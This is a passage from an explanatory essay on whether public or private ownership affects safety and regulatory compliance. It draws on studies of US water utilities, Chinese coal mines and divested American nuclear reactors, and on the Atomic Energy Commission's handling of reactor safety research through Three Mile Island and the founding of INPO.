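Konisky and Teodoro assume that every operator compares the cost of obeying a rule with the expected cost of breaking it. New equipment costs public and private owners the same, but a public manager must also win political support for higher charges or taxes. A private firm can usually pass the cost on to customers by raising prices or, if it is a regulated monopoly, by formally applying to the body that sets its rates. Breaking the rule also costs the firm more, because regulators penalize firms more readily and bad publicity can lose it customers and share value.

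Suppose a water filter costs $1 million, and the fine for not having one is $2 million. A private utility would also have to spend $100,000 to get a rate increase approved, and it has a 60% chance of a fine if it does nothing. It installs the filter, because $1.1 million is less than the expected fine of $1.2 million. A public manager considers a fight with the city council equivalent to a $300,000 cost, and the chance of a fine is only 40%. The manager puts off installing the filter, because $1.3 million is more than the expected fine of $800,000.

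Regulators also weigh whether enforcement against a public body is likely to work. A city utility pays its fines with public money, and a regulator cannot close a town's only water supply. Public bodies also have allies in legislatures. The TVA lost a series of administrative and court cases over whether its Tellico Dam broke environmental law, then obtained an exemption from Congress. A regulator that expects to lose in this way may decide not to bring a case.

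This explanation fits the violation figures, but Konisky and Teodoro did not measure the political costs. The penalty results are the most direct test of how regulators behave, and two of the three are inconclusive. Konisky also warned against treating the study as a simple argument for privatization, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*. He said privatization could reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure, and that governments could instead give public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

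### Objections and conflicting water studies

Selection could explain the gap if public utilities and hospitals serve places that are harder to serve. Konisky and Teodoro respond that they compared similar facilities and adjusted for local poverty and unemployment. Their figures cover whole counties, and they argue that this imprecision makes an ownership effect harder to find. That is true of random error, but selection could still explain the gap if public plants were systematically older or served the poorest parts of a county. The air analysis has no measure of a plant's age or fuel.

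Counting violations also doesn't show how many people became ill, and many of the water violations were missed tests or late reports. Konisky and Teodoro think these are better evidence about the effect of ownership, because managers control testing and reporting but not the quality of the river they draw from. A missed test can also hide contaminated water.

Sorensen Montoya, at the University of Colorado, comes closer to measuring harm by looking at what was in the water. She followed municipal water systems that private companies bought and compared their changes with those in similar systems that stayed public. After a sale, violations fell by 1.4, an index of regulated contaminants fell by 20%, and an index of those that immediately threaten health fell by 30%. A buyer may bring money that the town could not raise, so the improvement could come from investment as much as from private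 management.

Wallsten and Kosec (2008) report the main contrary result in *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition*, using data on every American community water system from 1997 to 2003. They concluded that ownership generally made no difference to compliance, but that systems committed fewer violations where there was more "benchmark competition", meaning that customers or regulators could compare a utility with others. Konisky and Teodoro answer that Wallsten and Kosec's analysis does contain several differences between public and private systems, and that the two studies broadly agree after accounting for differences in method. The samples also differ, because Konisky and Teodoro left out systems serving fewer than 10,000 people, and most American water systems are small.

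In EPA's *Compliance Evaluation of Community Water Systems in the United States* (2024), about 6% of private systems and 6% of local-government systems had a health violation in 2021. But most private systems serve 500 people or fewer, and small systems break more rules regardless of who owns them. With size and water source held constant, private systems had 17% lower odds of a health violation than local-government systems (95% confidence interval, 9% to 24%). Their odds of other violations were 4% lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

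Differences among public owners were larger than the difference between public and private owners. The odds of a health violation were almost three times as high for systems owned by Native American tribes as for those owned by local governments. System size, water source and ownership together explained only about 2% of the variation in health violations, so knowing who owns a particular town's system helps little in predicting whether its water is safe.

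*Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (2020) also found more health-related violations in public systems, but it found fewer monitoring and reporting violations there, whereas Konisky and Teodoro found more. The finding that public systems have more health violations therefore looks fairly robust, but the larger gap Konisky and Teodoro found in monitoring violations may depend on which systems a researcher includes.

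The studies that classify owners using the EPA's database may also misclassify some facilities. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the database contains inaccurate ownership information, which the EPA neither verifies nor corrects. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real difference between public and private facilities rather than create a false one, but the mistakes may not be random.

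### Deaths in China's coal mines

In China, state coal mines had lower death rates than other coal mines. *Occupational Safety in China's Coal Mining Industry* puts the rate in state mines at about 2 deaths per million tonnes of coal in most years after 1980, and below 1 from 2006. In other mines, the rate climbed in the 1980s and exceeded 12 in some years after the mid-1990s. It fell after 2006, rose again in 2009, and was 4.32 in 2010, more than four times the rate in state mines.

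The "other" mines included joint ventures and mines that townships and villages owned collectively, as well as private ones, so the figures partly compare higher levels of government with lower ones. *Regulating Death at Coalmines* (Wang, 2006) describes how these mines spread after 1983, when the central government, short of coal, encouraged almost anyone to dig. There were about 10,000 township, village and individual mines in 1980 and more than 100,000 by 1991. By the mid-1990s, they produced about half of China's coal. Most individually owned mines had fewer than ten workers, and many lacked adequate ventilation.

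Size and capital could explain much of the gap. A large mine can spread the cost of gas monitors and trained staff over millions of tonnes of coal, whereas small mines often hired untrained farm workers. Counting deaths per tonne also makes mines with more machinery look safer. Suppose one miner in 1,000 dies each year at each of two mines, but each miner produces 500 tonnes a year at the first and 100 at the second. The first mine then has 2 deaths per million tonnes and the second has 10. A gap almost as large as China's could therefore appear even if every miner faced the same danger, although the reports of unventilated shafts suggest the danger was not the same.

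Geology may also have contributed, since small operators often dug at the edges of state coalfields. The national figures do not compare state and private mines of the same size on similar seams, so they cannot separate the effects of geology and ownership.

*Occupational Safety in China's Coal Mining Industry* also compares two state mines in the city of Huaibei. The larger had about four times as many workers but fewer than a quarter as many recorded breaches of safety rules, and it had no accidents from 2004 to 2009. The study attributes the larger mine's better record to managers who put safety ahead of cutting costs. With only two mines, it is hard to separate the effect of management from that of size, but the comparison shows that safety records can differ widely between state mines.

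Under-reporting is less likely to explain the gap. For the true death rates to have been equal in 2010, state mines would have had to conceal more than three-quarters of their deaths, even if the others reported every one. Small mines had plenty of reason to hide deaths too. The rate for all Chinese mines fell from about 3.1 deaths per million tonnes in 2004 to about 0.1 in 2017, and this improvement also seems real. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, considers it almost impossible that false figures account for it.

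State mines still had most of the accidents that killed more than 30 people, probably in part because a large mine has more people underground at once. After more than 100 miners died at a state mine in Heilongjiang, China Labour Bulletin, a labour-rights group in Hong Kong, argued that managers of state mines were as fixated on profit as private owners. Wang reports that competition from small mines and the loss of subsidies made state managers pay more attention to the market and less to safety procedures, even at pits with excellent records.

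### Local officials and mine owners

Enforcement also differed between the mines. The Chinese government had some control over safety standards in large state mines but virtually none in small private ones, according to a U.S. Congress hearing record (2005). Local governments were supposed to police the small mines, but some depended on them for tax revenue, and some officials took bribes. When a flood killed 81 miners in Nandan County in 2001, local officials helped the owner cover it up, and investigators later found that the county head had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes.

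Jia and Nie (2011), in *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, studied the effect of such arrangements within the state sector, so the type of owner stayed the same. In their model, a mine can use a safe method or a more profitable but dangerous one, which requires a local official's permission. The official shares in the revenue and can take a bribe, but is punished if an accident comes to light. Collusion becomes more attractive when local government gets a larger share of the revenue, while press coverage discourages it.

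In March 1998, China's central government handed the management of its most important coal mines to the provinces. In February 2001, it put safety supervision back under a central agency. Jia and Nie studied death rates at these mines from 1995 to 2005 and found a sharp rise while the provinces were in charge. The timing alone is weak evidence that provincial control caused the rise, because coal prices collapsed in the same years and left mines with less money for safety.

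A comparison between provinces is more persuasive. During the three years of provincial control, death rates were about twice as high where the vice-governor responsible for safety was a native of the province. Jia and Nie reason that natives had trusted local contacts, which made corrupt deals easier. They found no sign that natives had been sent to provinces that were already more dangerous. The evidence is indirect because they could not observe the bribes, but a national fall in coal prices would not by itself explain why the vice-governor's birthplace mattered.

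### Money and enforcement

The American and Chinese results are compatible if ownership matters mostly because it affects how easily operators can raise money and how likely they are to be punished. An American city utility may struggle to raise its rates, and its regulator may hesitate to fine it. A village mine in China had little capital, and the officials who should have closed it often profited from keeping it open. The safer operators were private in America and state-owned in China, but in both countries they could probably pay for compliance more easily and were probably easier for regulators to discipline.

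On this reading, a change of owner improves compliance only if the new owner has more money or faces stricter enforcement, and a facility can get more money or face stricter enforcement without being sold. *Water Works*, a study of American drinking water, found that loans to water systems under the Safe Drinking Water Act reduced pollution. In Huaibei, deaths and serious injuries at both state mines fell rapidly after the central government tightened its safety rules in 2005, although the mines remained state-owned.

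## American reactors sold to competitive power companies

Konisky and Teodoro compared public facilities with private ones, so the two groups may have differed in ways their data did not capture. American nuclear power allows a stronger comparison. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities transferred 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sell electricity at market prices. Economists can compare the same reactor before and after the transfer, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated its safety throughout.

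### What changed hands

Until the late 1990s, a typical American utility had a local monopoly, and a state commission set its prices to cover its operating costs and a return on its investments. If a reactor broke down, the utility ran a more expensive coal or gas plant and usually passed the extra cost to its customers. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, argue that this left utilities with very little financial reason to run their reactors well. Some states had tried offering bonuses for good performance, with mixed results. Then a group of states, mainly in the Northeast and Midwest, opened electricity generation to competition and pressed utilities to part with their power stations.

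Nearly all the sellers were private. The only state body on Davis and Wolfram's list is the Power Authority of New York, which sold the FitzPatrick and Indian Point 3 reactors to Entergy, a private company, in November 2000. In at least half of the 48 cases, the reactor stayed within the same corporate group. Commonwealth Edison's ten reactors in Illinois, for example, passed to its parent company, Exelon. Economists call both the sales and these internal transfers "divestiture". Divestiture usually changed how the owner earned money but not whether the owner was public or private, so the results are evidence about market pressure much more than about state ownership.

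The British government privatized its newer nuclear plants in 1996, a sale of state-owned reactors with no American equivalent. According to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, American researchers studied British nuclear power along with US airlines and railways, and found no evidence that deregulation had led to widespread safety lapses.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

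Suppose that the reactors that utilities later divest average 1.0 unplanned shutdowns a year at first, and the reactors they keep average 1.1. Some years later, the averages are 0.5 and 0.8.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divested reactors | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reactors utilities kept | 1.1 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Difference | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Divestiture can account for only part of the fall of 0.5, because shutdowns also became rarer at reactors that utilities kept, and only part of the final gap of 0.3, because the divested reactors started 0.1 lower. Subtracting the change at the kept reactors from the change at the divested ones leaves an effect of −0.2. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything fixed about a reactor, such as its design, and of anything that affects all reactors alike, such as a new federal rule. It assumes that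 without divestiture, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, used this method on safety records up to 2009. She published the study a year later as *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*. For events that can be counted, she compared percentage changes instead of subtracting averages, but the reasoning is the same.

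Her assumption is fairly plausible, because utilities did not pick which reactors to divest one by one. In every state except Michigan, either all the reactors changed hands or none did. States were more likely to deregulate if they had liberal politics and high electricity prices, and Hausman knew of no case in which poor nuclear safety had played a part. From 1996 to 1998, before any reactor changed hands, the reactors that utilities later divested had safety records similar to those of the other reactors. But NRC enforcement actions were rising at the later-divested reactors relative to the others, so some of the later fall in enforcement could be a return to normal.

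### Shutdowns, fires and violations

Hausman counted events far more common than meltdowns. The main one is the "initiating event", an unplanned shutdown or other unplanned change in a reactor's power. The average reactor had slightly fewer than one a year, and owners can't easily hide them because the grid meters a plant's output. She also counted fires, which happened about once every 14 years at the average reactor, and "escalated" enforcement actions, in which the NRC issues a formal notice of violation, a fine or an order. Like the pollution and mining figures, these counts don't measure research.

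The intervals below follow from the standard errors she reports.

| Measure | Change after divestiture | 95% interval | Change at equal output | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | −17% | −36% to +6% | −28% | −44% to −9% |
| Fires | −46% | −77% to +25% | −54% | −80% to +10% |
| Escalated enforcement | −35% | −60% to +6% | −42% | −67% to −1% |

The "equal output" columns matter because divested reactors also ran more of the time, and a running reactor has more chances to malfunction than an idle one. Davis and Wolfram used monthly records since 1970 and found that divestiture raised a reactor's output by about 10 percentage points of its design capacity, with a standard error of 2. Most of the gain came from fewer days out of service. The gain is large partly because several of these reactors had been out of service for more than a year in the late 1990s, but it is still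 7 to 9 points when those long outages are excluded. A replication, *Electricity Market Deregulation* (2019), confirmed the effect on output with additional years of data.

Hausman also checked the adjustment with simple arithmetic. If output rose by 10% and initiating events normally rise in proportion to output, divested reactors should have had 10% more events. They had 17% fewer, so the direct effect of divestiture was a fall of about 27%, close to the 28% in the table. The direct effect is the better measure of how carefully the new owners ran their plants. People who live near a reactor care more about the total number of events, but the evidence on that total is weaker because all three intervals include zero.

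Radiation exposure among workers is less informative. After divestiture, a plant's total exposure fell by an estimated 25% and the average worker's by 18%, but both figures are very uncertain. They also combine opposite results for the two American reactor types. Total exposure fell at boiling-water reactors but rose by a statistically significant amount at pressurized-water reactors.

Reactors that had opened in 1979 or later had about a third fewer initiating events after divestiture, while older ones showed almost no change. Leaving out any single plant made little difference to the overall results, so neither of New York's two state-owned reactors can explain the results on its own. But two reactors are far too few to show whether plants sold by a state improved more or less than those sold by private companies.

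### Why an idle reactor is expensive

A nuclear plant costs a great deal to build but little to run. Davis and Wolfram calculate that, at typical wholesale prices of the time, a plant with two large reactors earned about $120,000 for each extra hour it operated, nearly all of it profit. After divestiture, the company's shareholders bore the loss if the plant stopped.

Suppose one of those reactors has a worn pump that would cost $1 million to replace during its next refuelling. If the owner doesn't replace it, the pump has a 20% chance of failing within the year and stopping the reactor for ten days. At $60,000 an hour, the stoppage would cost $14.4 million, so the expected loss is about $2.9 million and the owner replaces the pump. A price-regulated utility that could pass 90% of the loss on to customers would expect to lose only $290,000. It might still replace the pump if it could also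 charge customers for the new one, so theory alone can't show whether price regulation leads to more maintenance or less.

Hausman puts the argument into a model. With its symbols slightly simplified, the owner chooses an amount of maintenance, *a*, to maximize

(1 − *r*(*a*))π − *r*(*a*)*k* − *c*(*a*, π) − *s*(*a*)θ*H*

Here π is the profit from running, *r*(*a*) is the chance of an unplanned outage, and *k* is the extra cost of an outage, such as repairs. The cost of maintenance is *c*(*a*, π), which includes profit lost while the plant is down for the work. The chance of an unsafe event is *s*(*a*), the harm it would do is *H*, and θ is the share of that harm the owner pays for.

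If θ is zero, the last term disappears, but the owner still pays for maintenance because it makes outages less likely. When the same work also prevents accidents, the public gets some additional safety, though less than would be worth paying for. For American reactors, θ is well below one in a large accident. As of 2010, federal law required owners to carry $375 million of private insurance and to pay up to about $112 million per reactor into a shared pool, and it made the government responsible for claims above those amounts.

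In the model, market pressure can discourage safety work that does nothing to prevent outages. If the worn pump belonged to a backup cooling system, which the plant needs only in an emergency, replacing it would protect the neighbours but not the owner's revenue. If the work also required a shutdown, higher profits from running the plant would make the owner less willing to do it. Market pressure could then improve the shutdown figures while weakening protection against a rare disaster. The NRC can reduce this danger by ordering a plant with a faulty backup system to shut down, because the fault then costs the owner revenue.

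Developers in a race can gain by cutting safety work to finish first. Reactor owners get no reward for being ahead of one another, and a component failure often stops their own plant, but they do compete on cost. At six divested plants with staffing records, average employment fell by 18% between the late 1990s and 2002, compared with 6.5% at 24 plants that utilities kept. Six plants is a small sample, and the records don't show which jobs were lost.

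### A replication with weaker results

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the research on initiating events and corrected what they considered errors in its methods and data. Their corrections made the effect of divestiture much smaller and less statistically significant. When they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only earlier data, the effect was no longer significant in any of their checks. Hausman (2019) responded to the issues they raised in *Comment*.

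Those two years may matter because new owners took time to improve their plants. The benefit would then be largest at the end of the period, and dropping the final years would hide it. Hausman's estimates suggest that the effect grew over time, although the trend for initiating events was not statistically significant. But two unusually good years at divested reactors, or two bad ones at other reactors, could produce the same pattern by chance. The claim that divestiture reduced unplanned shutdowns is therefore shaky.

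The evidence against a large decline in safety is stronger. The estimates for fires and enforcement actions, which Lei and Tsai did not criticize, also point towards improvement. Davis and Wolfram estimated that automatic emergency shutdowns fell by about 30%, with a p-value of 0.09. This adds some support, but their study isn't fully independent because it covered many of the same reactors and years. A modest rise in accidents or near misses remains possible, since a statistically insignificant result can't rule out either a small harm or a small benefit.

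Comparing divested reactors with those that utilities kept may also understate any benefit of divestiture. The industry's own safety institute passes good practices from one owner to another, so the utilities may have adopted practices used at the divested reactors.

Market reform may also have increased a danger that owners could not control, even where they managed their plants better. A reactor's fuel stays hot long after a shutdown, and the pumps that cool it normally draw power from the grid. In *Electricity Market Restructuring, Grid Reliability, and Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, Tsai studied grid faults that shut down American reactors or cut off their outside power between 1990 and 2011. These faults became significantly more likely in areas where a new regional operator took over the grid and ran a competitive market. Tsai traced the increase to changes in how operators ran the grid,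 with more power travelling longer distances, and found no sign that neglected equipment caused it.

### What the shutdown figures cannot capture

The most serious risk is a meltdown, and Hausman acknowledges in her summary of the research that nobody can measure that risk directly. She has to assume that plants with fewer shutdowns and fires are also less likely to melt down. This assumption is reasonable for many component failures, because an unplanned shutdown stresses the plant and tests its safety systems. It is less convincing for weaknesses that do not show in normal operation, such as a sea wall that is too low. An owner could run a plant without interruption for decades and have no commercial reason to study a flood that comes once in a thousand years.

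She also warns that the American result might not hold under weaker regulation. Lost revenue encourages safe operation partly because the NRC can close an unsafe plant. The NRC supervised reactors under both of the payment systems she compares, so her study does not support replacing safety regulation with market incentives.

Her final caveat concerns plants about to close. An owner who expects to sell power for another 20 years has a lot to lose from a breakdown, but one who plans to shut the reactor next year may skip a repair that would take five years to pay for itself. Several divested reactors have since closed, including Kewaunee in Wisconsin, Vermont Yankee, and Pilgrim in Massachusetts, which was the first sold. In September 2015, the NRC moved Pilgrim into its lowest performance category for a plant still allowed to operate, and a month later Entergy announced that it would close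 the reactor by 2019. Pilgrim shows that a plant under competitive ownership could perform poorly on safety while its commercial prospects were declining, but not that the decision to close made it less safe, because its problems had built up before the announcement.

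## Reactor safety research under the US Atomic Energy Commission and after Three Mile Island

Much of what American reactor owners know about how reactors can fail comes from research the federal government funded through the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the 1960s and 1970s. The AEC had a large budget, some of the country's best laboratories and no commercial rival, yet it repeatedly postponed safety research or kept the results quiet. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, the utilities, most of them private, set up their own safety institute.

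### A promoter that was also the regulator

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the AEC promoted and regulated commercial nuclear power and made the country's nuclear weapons. Walker (1992) reports in *Containing the Atom* that regulation received the least attention of these three tasks. Walker was a historian at the NRC, which let him write the book independently. Contractors employed most of the people who worked on AEC projects, about 125,000 in 1969, compared with about 7,200 at the agency itself. Union Carbide, a chemical company, ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and nine universities jointly ran Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island.

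The AEC's regulatory staff judged licence applications, relying on research controlled by the Division of Reactor Development, whose main job was to develop new kinds of reactor. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, also reviewed applications but could only advise.

By the mid-1960s, these groups worried mostly that a cooling pipe would break. Just after a shutdown, a reactor's fuel still gives off about 7% as much heat as at full power. If the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core quickly or the fuel will melt. Engineers had expected the concrete and steel containment building to hold the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. In 1966, the advisory committee warned that molten fuel might break through the containment in the much larger reactors that utilities were ordering. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling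 systems that nobody had tested at a realistic scale.

The committee drafted a letter calling for a vigorous research programme on emergency cooling and on designs that could survive a melted core. The commissioners asked it to hold the letter back, partly because they feared alarming the public and harming the industry, and appointed a task force instead. The committee's warning a year earlier that the steel vessel around the core might crack had more effect. One manufacturer's spokesman said the chance of a massive failure had been "reduced to zero", but the regulatory staff wrote stricter guidelines for building and inspecting the vessels, and the engineers' professional society adopted several of them. Better inspection was much cheaper than a new reactor design, which probably made that advice easier to accept.

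### An accident study that the AEC did not publish

In the 1950s, manufacturers and utilities were unwilling to build reactors without protection from the cost of a major accident. Private insurers offered $60 million of cover per plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million from the government, and victims with claims beyond that total would have to appeal to Congress. Scientists at Brookhaven had estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. The combined $560 million equaled 8% of that property damage.

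The Act was due to expire in 1967. In 1964, Congressman Chet Holifield asked the AEC to update the Brookhaven study before seeking an extension. The scientists modelled a reactor several times larger than in the original study, and assumed that its safety systems failed and that its containment had a large hole. They found that radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania. One early estimate put the deaths at up to 45,000, and a later draft put the damage at $17 billion.

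These results put the AEC in a difficult position. The industry needed the liability cap only if a reactor accident could do serious harm, but opponents of nuclear power, including the coal industry, would publicize any finding that the harm could be enormous. AEC officials pressed Brookhaven to assume that some safety systems would work, but the scientists replied that nobody had shown that they would.

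The AEC also hired a consulting firm, the Planning Research Corporation, to estimate how likely such an accident was. From about 1,500 reactor-years of operation without one, the firm was 95% confident that the chance was at most one in 500 per reactor per year. This matches the rule of three, which divides 3 by the reactor-years observed to get a 95% upper limit when no accident has occurred. The firm believed the true chance was lower, but there was too little operating experience to prove it.

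Clifford Beck, the AEC official in charge, showed the drafts to an industry association, whose reactor safety committee wanted the detailed results kept from the public. Commissioner John Palfrey argued for publication, pointing out that the AEC was considering reactors in cities while telling Congress that the risk was too great for manufacturers to bear. The AEC instead told Congress in a two-page letter that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 estimate, but gave no figures. Another commissioner persuaded a trade journal not to report that the study existed. Palfrey went along with the decision, and when an activist asked him for the report, he said there was none.

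WISE International, an antinuclear group, says critics obtained the update through a freedom-of-information request in 1973. The group says the update was finished in 1965, but Walker says it never got beyond drafts. He also argues that the secrecy did not deprive engineers of vital knowledge, because the update had no better data on accidents than the original. On his account, the government's laboratory did candid work, but the agency that commissioned it misled the public about the result.

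### Competition with the breeder reactor

In fiscal year 1963, the AEC spent about $24 million on reactor safety research. Its yearly spending peaked three years later, at roughly $35.4 million, and then fell. Between 1968 and 1971, the agency spent about $23 million a year on the safety of light-water reactors, the type that utilities were buying, compared with more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s. Over the same years, those reactors became larger and more numerous.

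Part of the reason was the cost of the Vietnam War and new social programmes, which led the White House to squeeze other budgets. Its budget office asked why safety research should cost more when the AEC was already licensing reactors as safe. The question was awkward for the AEC, which had also promoted those reactors, because arguing strongly for more research would have suggested that it should issue fewer licences.

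The other reason was the breeder reactor, a design that turns common uranium into more fuel than it consumes. The AEC and its overseers in Congress considered it the future of the industry. Milton Shaw, who ran the reactor development division, therefore cut light-water safety research to fund breeder safety research, which received $5.2 million in 1969 and $7 million in 1970. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), a 1970s chapter that Princeton University later put online, cites reporting in the journal *Science* that the agency had also diverted or failed to spend $12 million of its safety research money from 1965 to 1968, 8.5% of what Congress had appropriated.

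The most important project to suffer was the Loss-of-Fluid Test, a small reactor in Idaho in which researchers would deliberately let the cooling water escape. The AEC first hoped to have it ready by 1965. By early 1970, it expected the main tests to begin in late 1974, but the first one with a nuclear core did not take place until December 1978. Money was only one cause of the delay. In 1967, the AEC refocused the tests on emergency cooling, which meant redesigning the equipment. Shaw then insisted on strict quality standards for its parts. The private contractor, Phillips Petroleum, also managed the project badly, and an AEC report called its work "far short of being adequate".

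Reactor manufacturers tested their own designs and shared the cost of some government studies, but they resisted paying for more. They thought their reactors were already safe enough. According to Walker, an adviser who met them got the impression that they expected the AEC to pay for the answers because it had raised the questions.

### The emergency cooling hearings

In late 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests of emergency cooling. They heated a model core electrically, let its water escape through a break and then injected the emergency supply. About 90% of the new water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. This contradicted the computer models that the AEC used to judge whether emergency cooling would work, but the apparatus was too crude to show that a real system would fail. Its core was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor,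 and it had one cooling loop instead of two to four.

When the official reviewing the problem asked about further experiments, he learned that the test model was in pieces and that eight of the twelve researchers supporting the work were about to lose their jobs. The AEC did not tell its congressional overseers about the results until two of them heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. In June 1971, the AEC issued interim emergency cooling rules that allowed the metal tubes around the fuel to reach 2,300°F in an accident. At Oak Ridge, similar tubes had become brittle after 35 minutes at 1,950°F, and some had swollen and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the new limit. That same month, the AEC cancelled funding for the experiments on bursting tubes.

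The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was then contesting the licence of the Pilgrim reactor. Three of its members visited Oak Ridge in November 1971 and were surprised to find that the government's experts mostly agreed with them. The AEC opened national hearings in January 1972 to avoid arguing the same point at every plant, and the hearings ran until July 1973. It released many internal memos after the critics threatened to sue, and the critics received others in unmarked envelopes.

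The memos and testimony showed that doubts about the rules were common inside the AEC and its laboratories. Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that studied how reactor systems perform, had advised against the whole approach before the rules came out. Philip Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, said many colleagues shared his concerns, and he read out 28 names. A member of the task force that drafted the rules testified that if one variable were 20% lower, approved cooling systems might not prevent a meltdown. The task force's chairman disagreed but conceded that this colleague understood the point better than he did.

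J. Curtis Haire, who managed reactor safety research for the AEC's main contractor in Idaho, testified that Shaw's office had made his laboratory remove almost all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Shaw accepted the word "censoring" and defended the practice as a way to keep speculation out of reports. Haire disagreed and said Shaw's office wanted to avoid answering public questions about safety.

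The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post in early January 1972, shortly before the hearings opened. Haire lost his position as manager after he testified, although officials denied this was a reprisal. The president of Haire's company had warned employees that their jobs might change if their comments damaged relations with the AEC. Working for a private contractor gave Haire little protection, because the contractor depended on the agency he was criticizing. Oak Ridge's director, by contrast, told his staff to testify fully.

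*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* is sympathetic to the critics, but its most damaging evidence comes from the AEC's own staff and contractors. In December 1973, the AEC issued stricter rules that lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and also applied to reactors already licensed.

### A separate regulator and longer reviews

The hearings damaged the AEC's credibility, and in 1974 Congress voted to abolish it. In January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and a new energy agency took over the laboratories, weapons work and reactor development. The NRC had its own research office, so regulators no longer had to ask officials who promoted nuclear power for safety experiments, although the NRC still hired the national laboratories to carry them out.

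In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) tested whether reactors with longer licensing reviews were safer afterwards. He counted the events that operators must report to the NRC, such as unplanned shutdowns and failures of safety equipment, at 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020. Among reactors of similar age and size in the same year, a 1% longer review of the operating licence was associated with about 0.4% fewer events.

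The average review took 21 months for licences issued before July 1971, when a court ruling forced the AEC to study environmental effects more thoroughly. For applications filed after the ruling, it took 82 months, or 3.9 times as long. Benson's estimate implies 42% fewer events at a reactor with the longer review, because 3.9 to the power of −0.4 is about 0.58.

He does not claim that the reviews caused the difference, and there are reasons to doubt that they did. A review could take longer because the utility ran short of money or expected less demand for power, and so built the plant more slowly. The length of the earlier construction-permit review was unrelated to later events. So was the number of times a utility amended its safety report, although amendments are a more direct sign that a review changed something. The result gives some support to the view that scrutiny helps, but it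 is not strong evidence.

### Three Mile Island and the utilities' institute

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve on a reactor at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators, misled by their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and turned most of the cooling off. About half the core melted, although little radioactivity escaped. The AEC's cooling research had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but this accident began with a small leak that the operators misunderstood.

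Some people in the industry already knew about the hazard. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor from the same manufacturer. Its operators also cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

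The Three Mile Island accident cost the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, far more than it cost the public. According to Dubin and Rothwell's *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987), the company had to borrow to buy replacement power and faced a clean-up bill of about $1 billion. Its undamaged reactor at the site did not restart until October 1985.

An accident at one utility's reactor could also hurt the others. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing licences until February 1980, and a second accident might have led it to close reactors across the country. The companies also shared the cost of accident claims through an industry fund. In 1987, each owner would have paid up to $5 million per reactor into the fund after a serious accident, once $160 million of private insurance had run out. With about 100 reactors, the insurance and the fund together came to $660 million, and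 the companies owed nothing beyond that.

Utilities probably worried less about the shared fund than about a forced shutdown. Dubin and Rothwell assume that a utility would lose about $100 million a year while its reactor was closed, even after customers had paid most of the cost of replacement power. At that rate, an 18-day closure would cost as much as the $5 million payment. A utility with an excellent plant could therefore lose a lot of money because of a careless utility hundreds of miles away, whose plant it had no right to inspect.

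In December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to give themselves that right. Every company that ran a commercial reactor joined, as did public owners such as the Tennessee Valley Authority. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other plants spends a week or two at each site, watching operators work and checking procedures. INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

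The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot fine or close a plant, so it relies largely on embarrassment. At a private annual meeting, chief executives learn how each other's plants were rated, and the head of a badly rated plant has to face colleagues whose own businesses the plant puts at risk. Ratings also affect what owners pay the industry's mutual insurer, which requires them to belong to INPO.

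INPO and a research centre funded by the utilities also began to collect incident reports from every plant. Analysts look for faults that could occur at other plants and send out recommendations, and inspection teams check whether plants have followed them. This analysis is itself safety research, and it was designed to catch warnings like the one from Davis-Besse. Utilities had little to lose by sharing it in 1980, because most had local monopolies and did not compete for customers. The arrangement has survived the sale of many reactors to competitive power companies, probably because those companies still suffer if another owner has an accident.

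### Insurance as a safety incentive

The shared liability fund did less to reward careful owners, because a company whose reactor had an accident would pay no more into it than the others. Dubin and Rothwell modelled the most profitable time for an owner to install safety equipment that the NRC required without setting a deadline. They assumed that the equipment would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%, and that its price would fall as other utilities installed it, which gave owners a reason to wait.

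| Maximum payment after an accident | Reduction for installing the equipment | Most profitable time to install |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | None | After 3.81 years |
| $65 million | None | After 3.58 years |
| $65 million | 30% | After 1.65 years |

Raising everyone's payment thirteenfold brought the installation forward by less than three months, while letting safer plants pay less had a much larger effect. The exact times depend on assumptions about costs and on the assumption that owners calculate carefully. Linking insurance to ratings might therefore matter more than the overall size of the payments. Congress raised the maximum payment sharply in 1988.

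### Candour and secrecy

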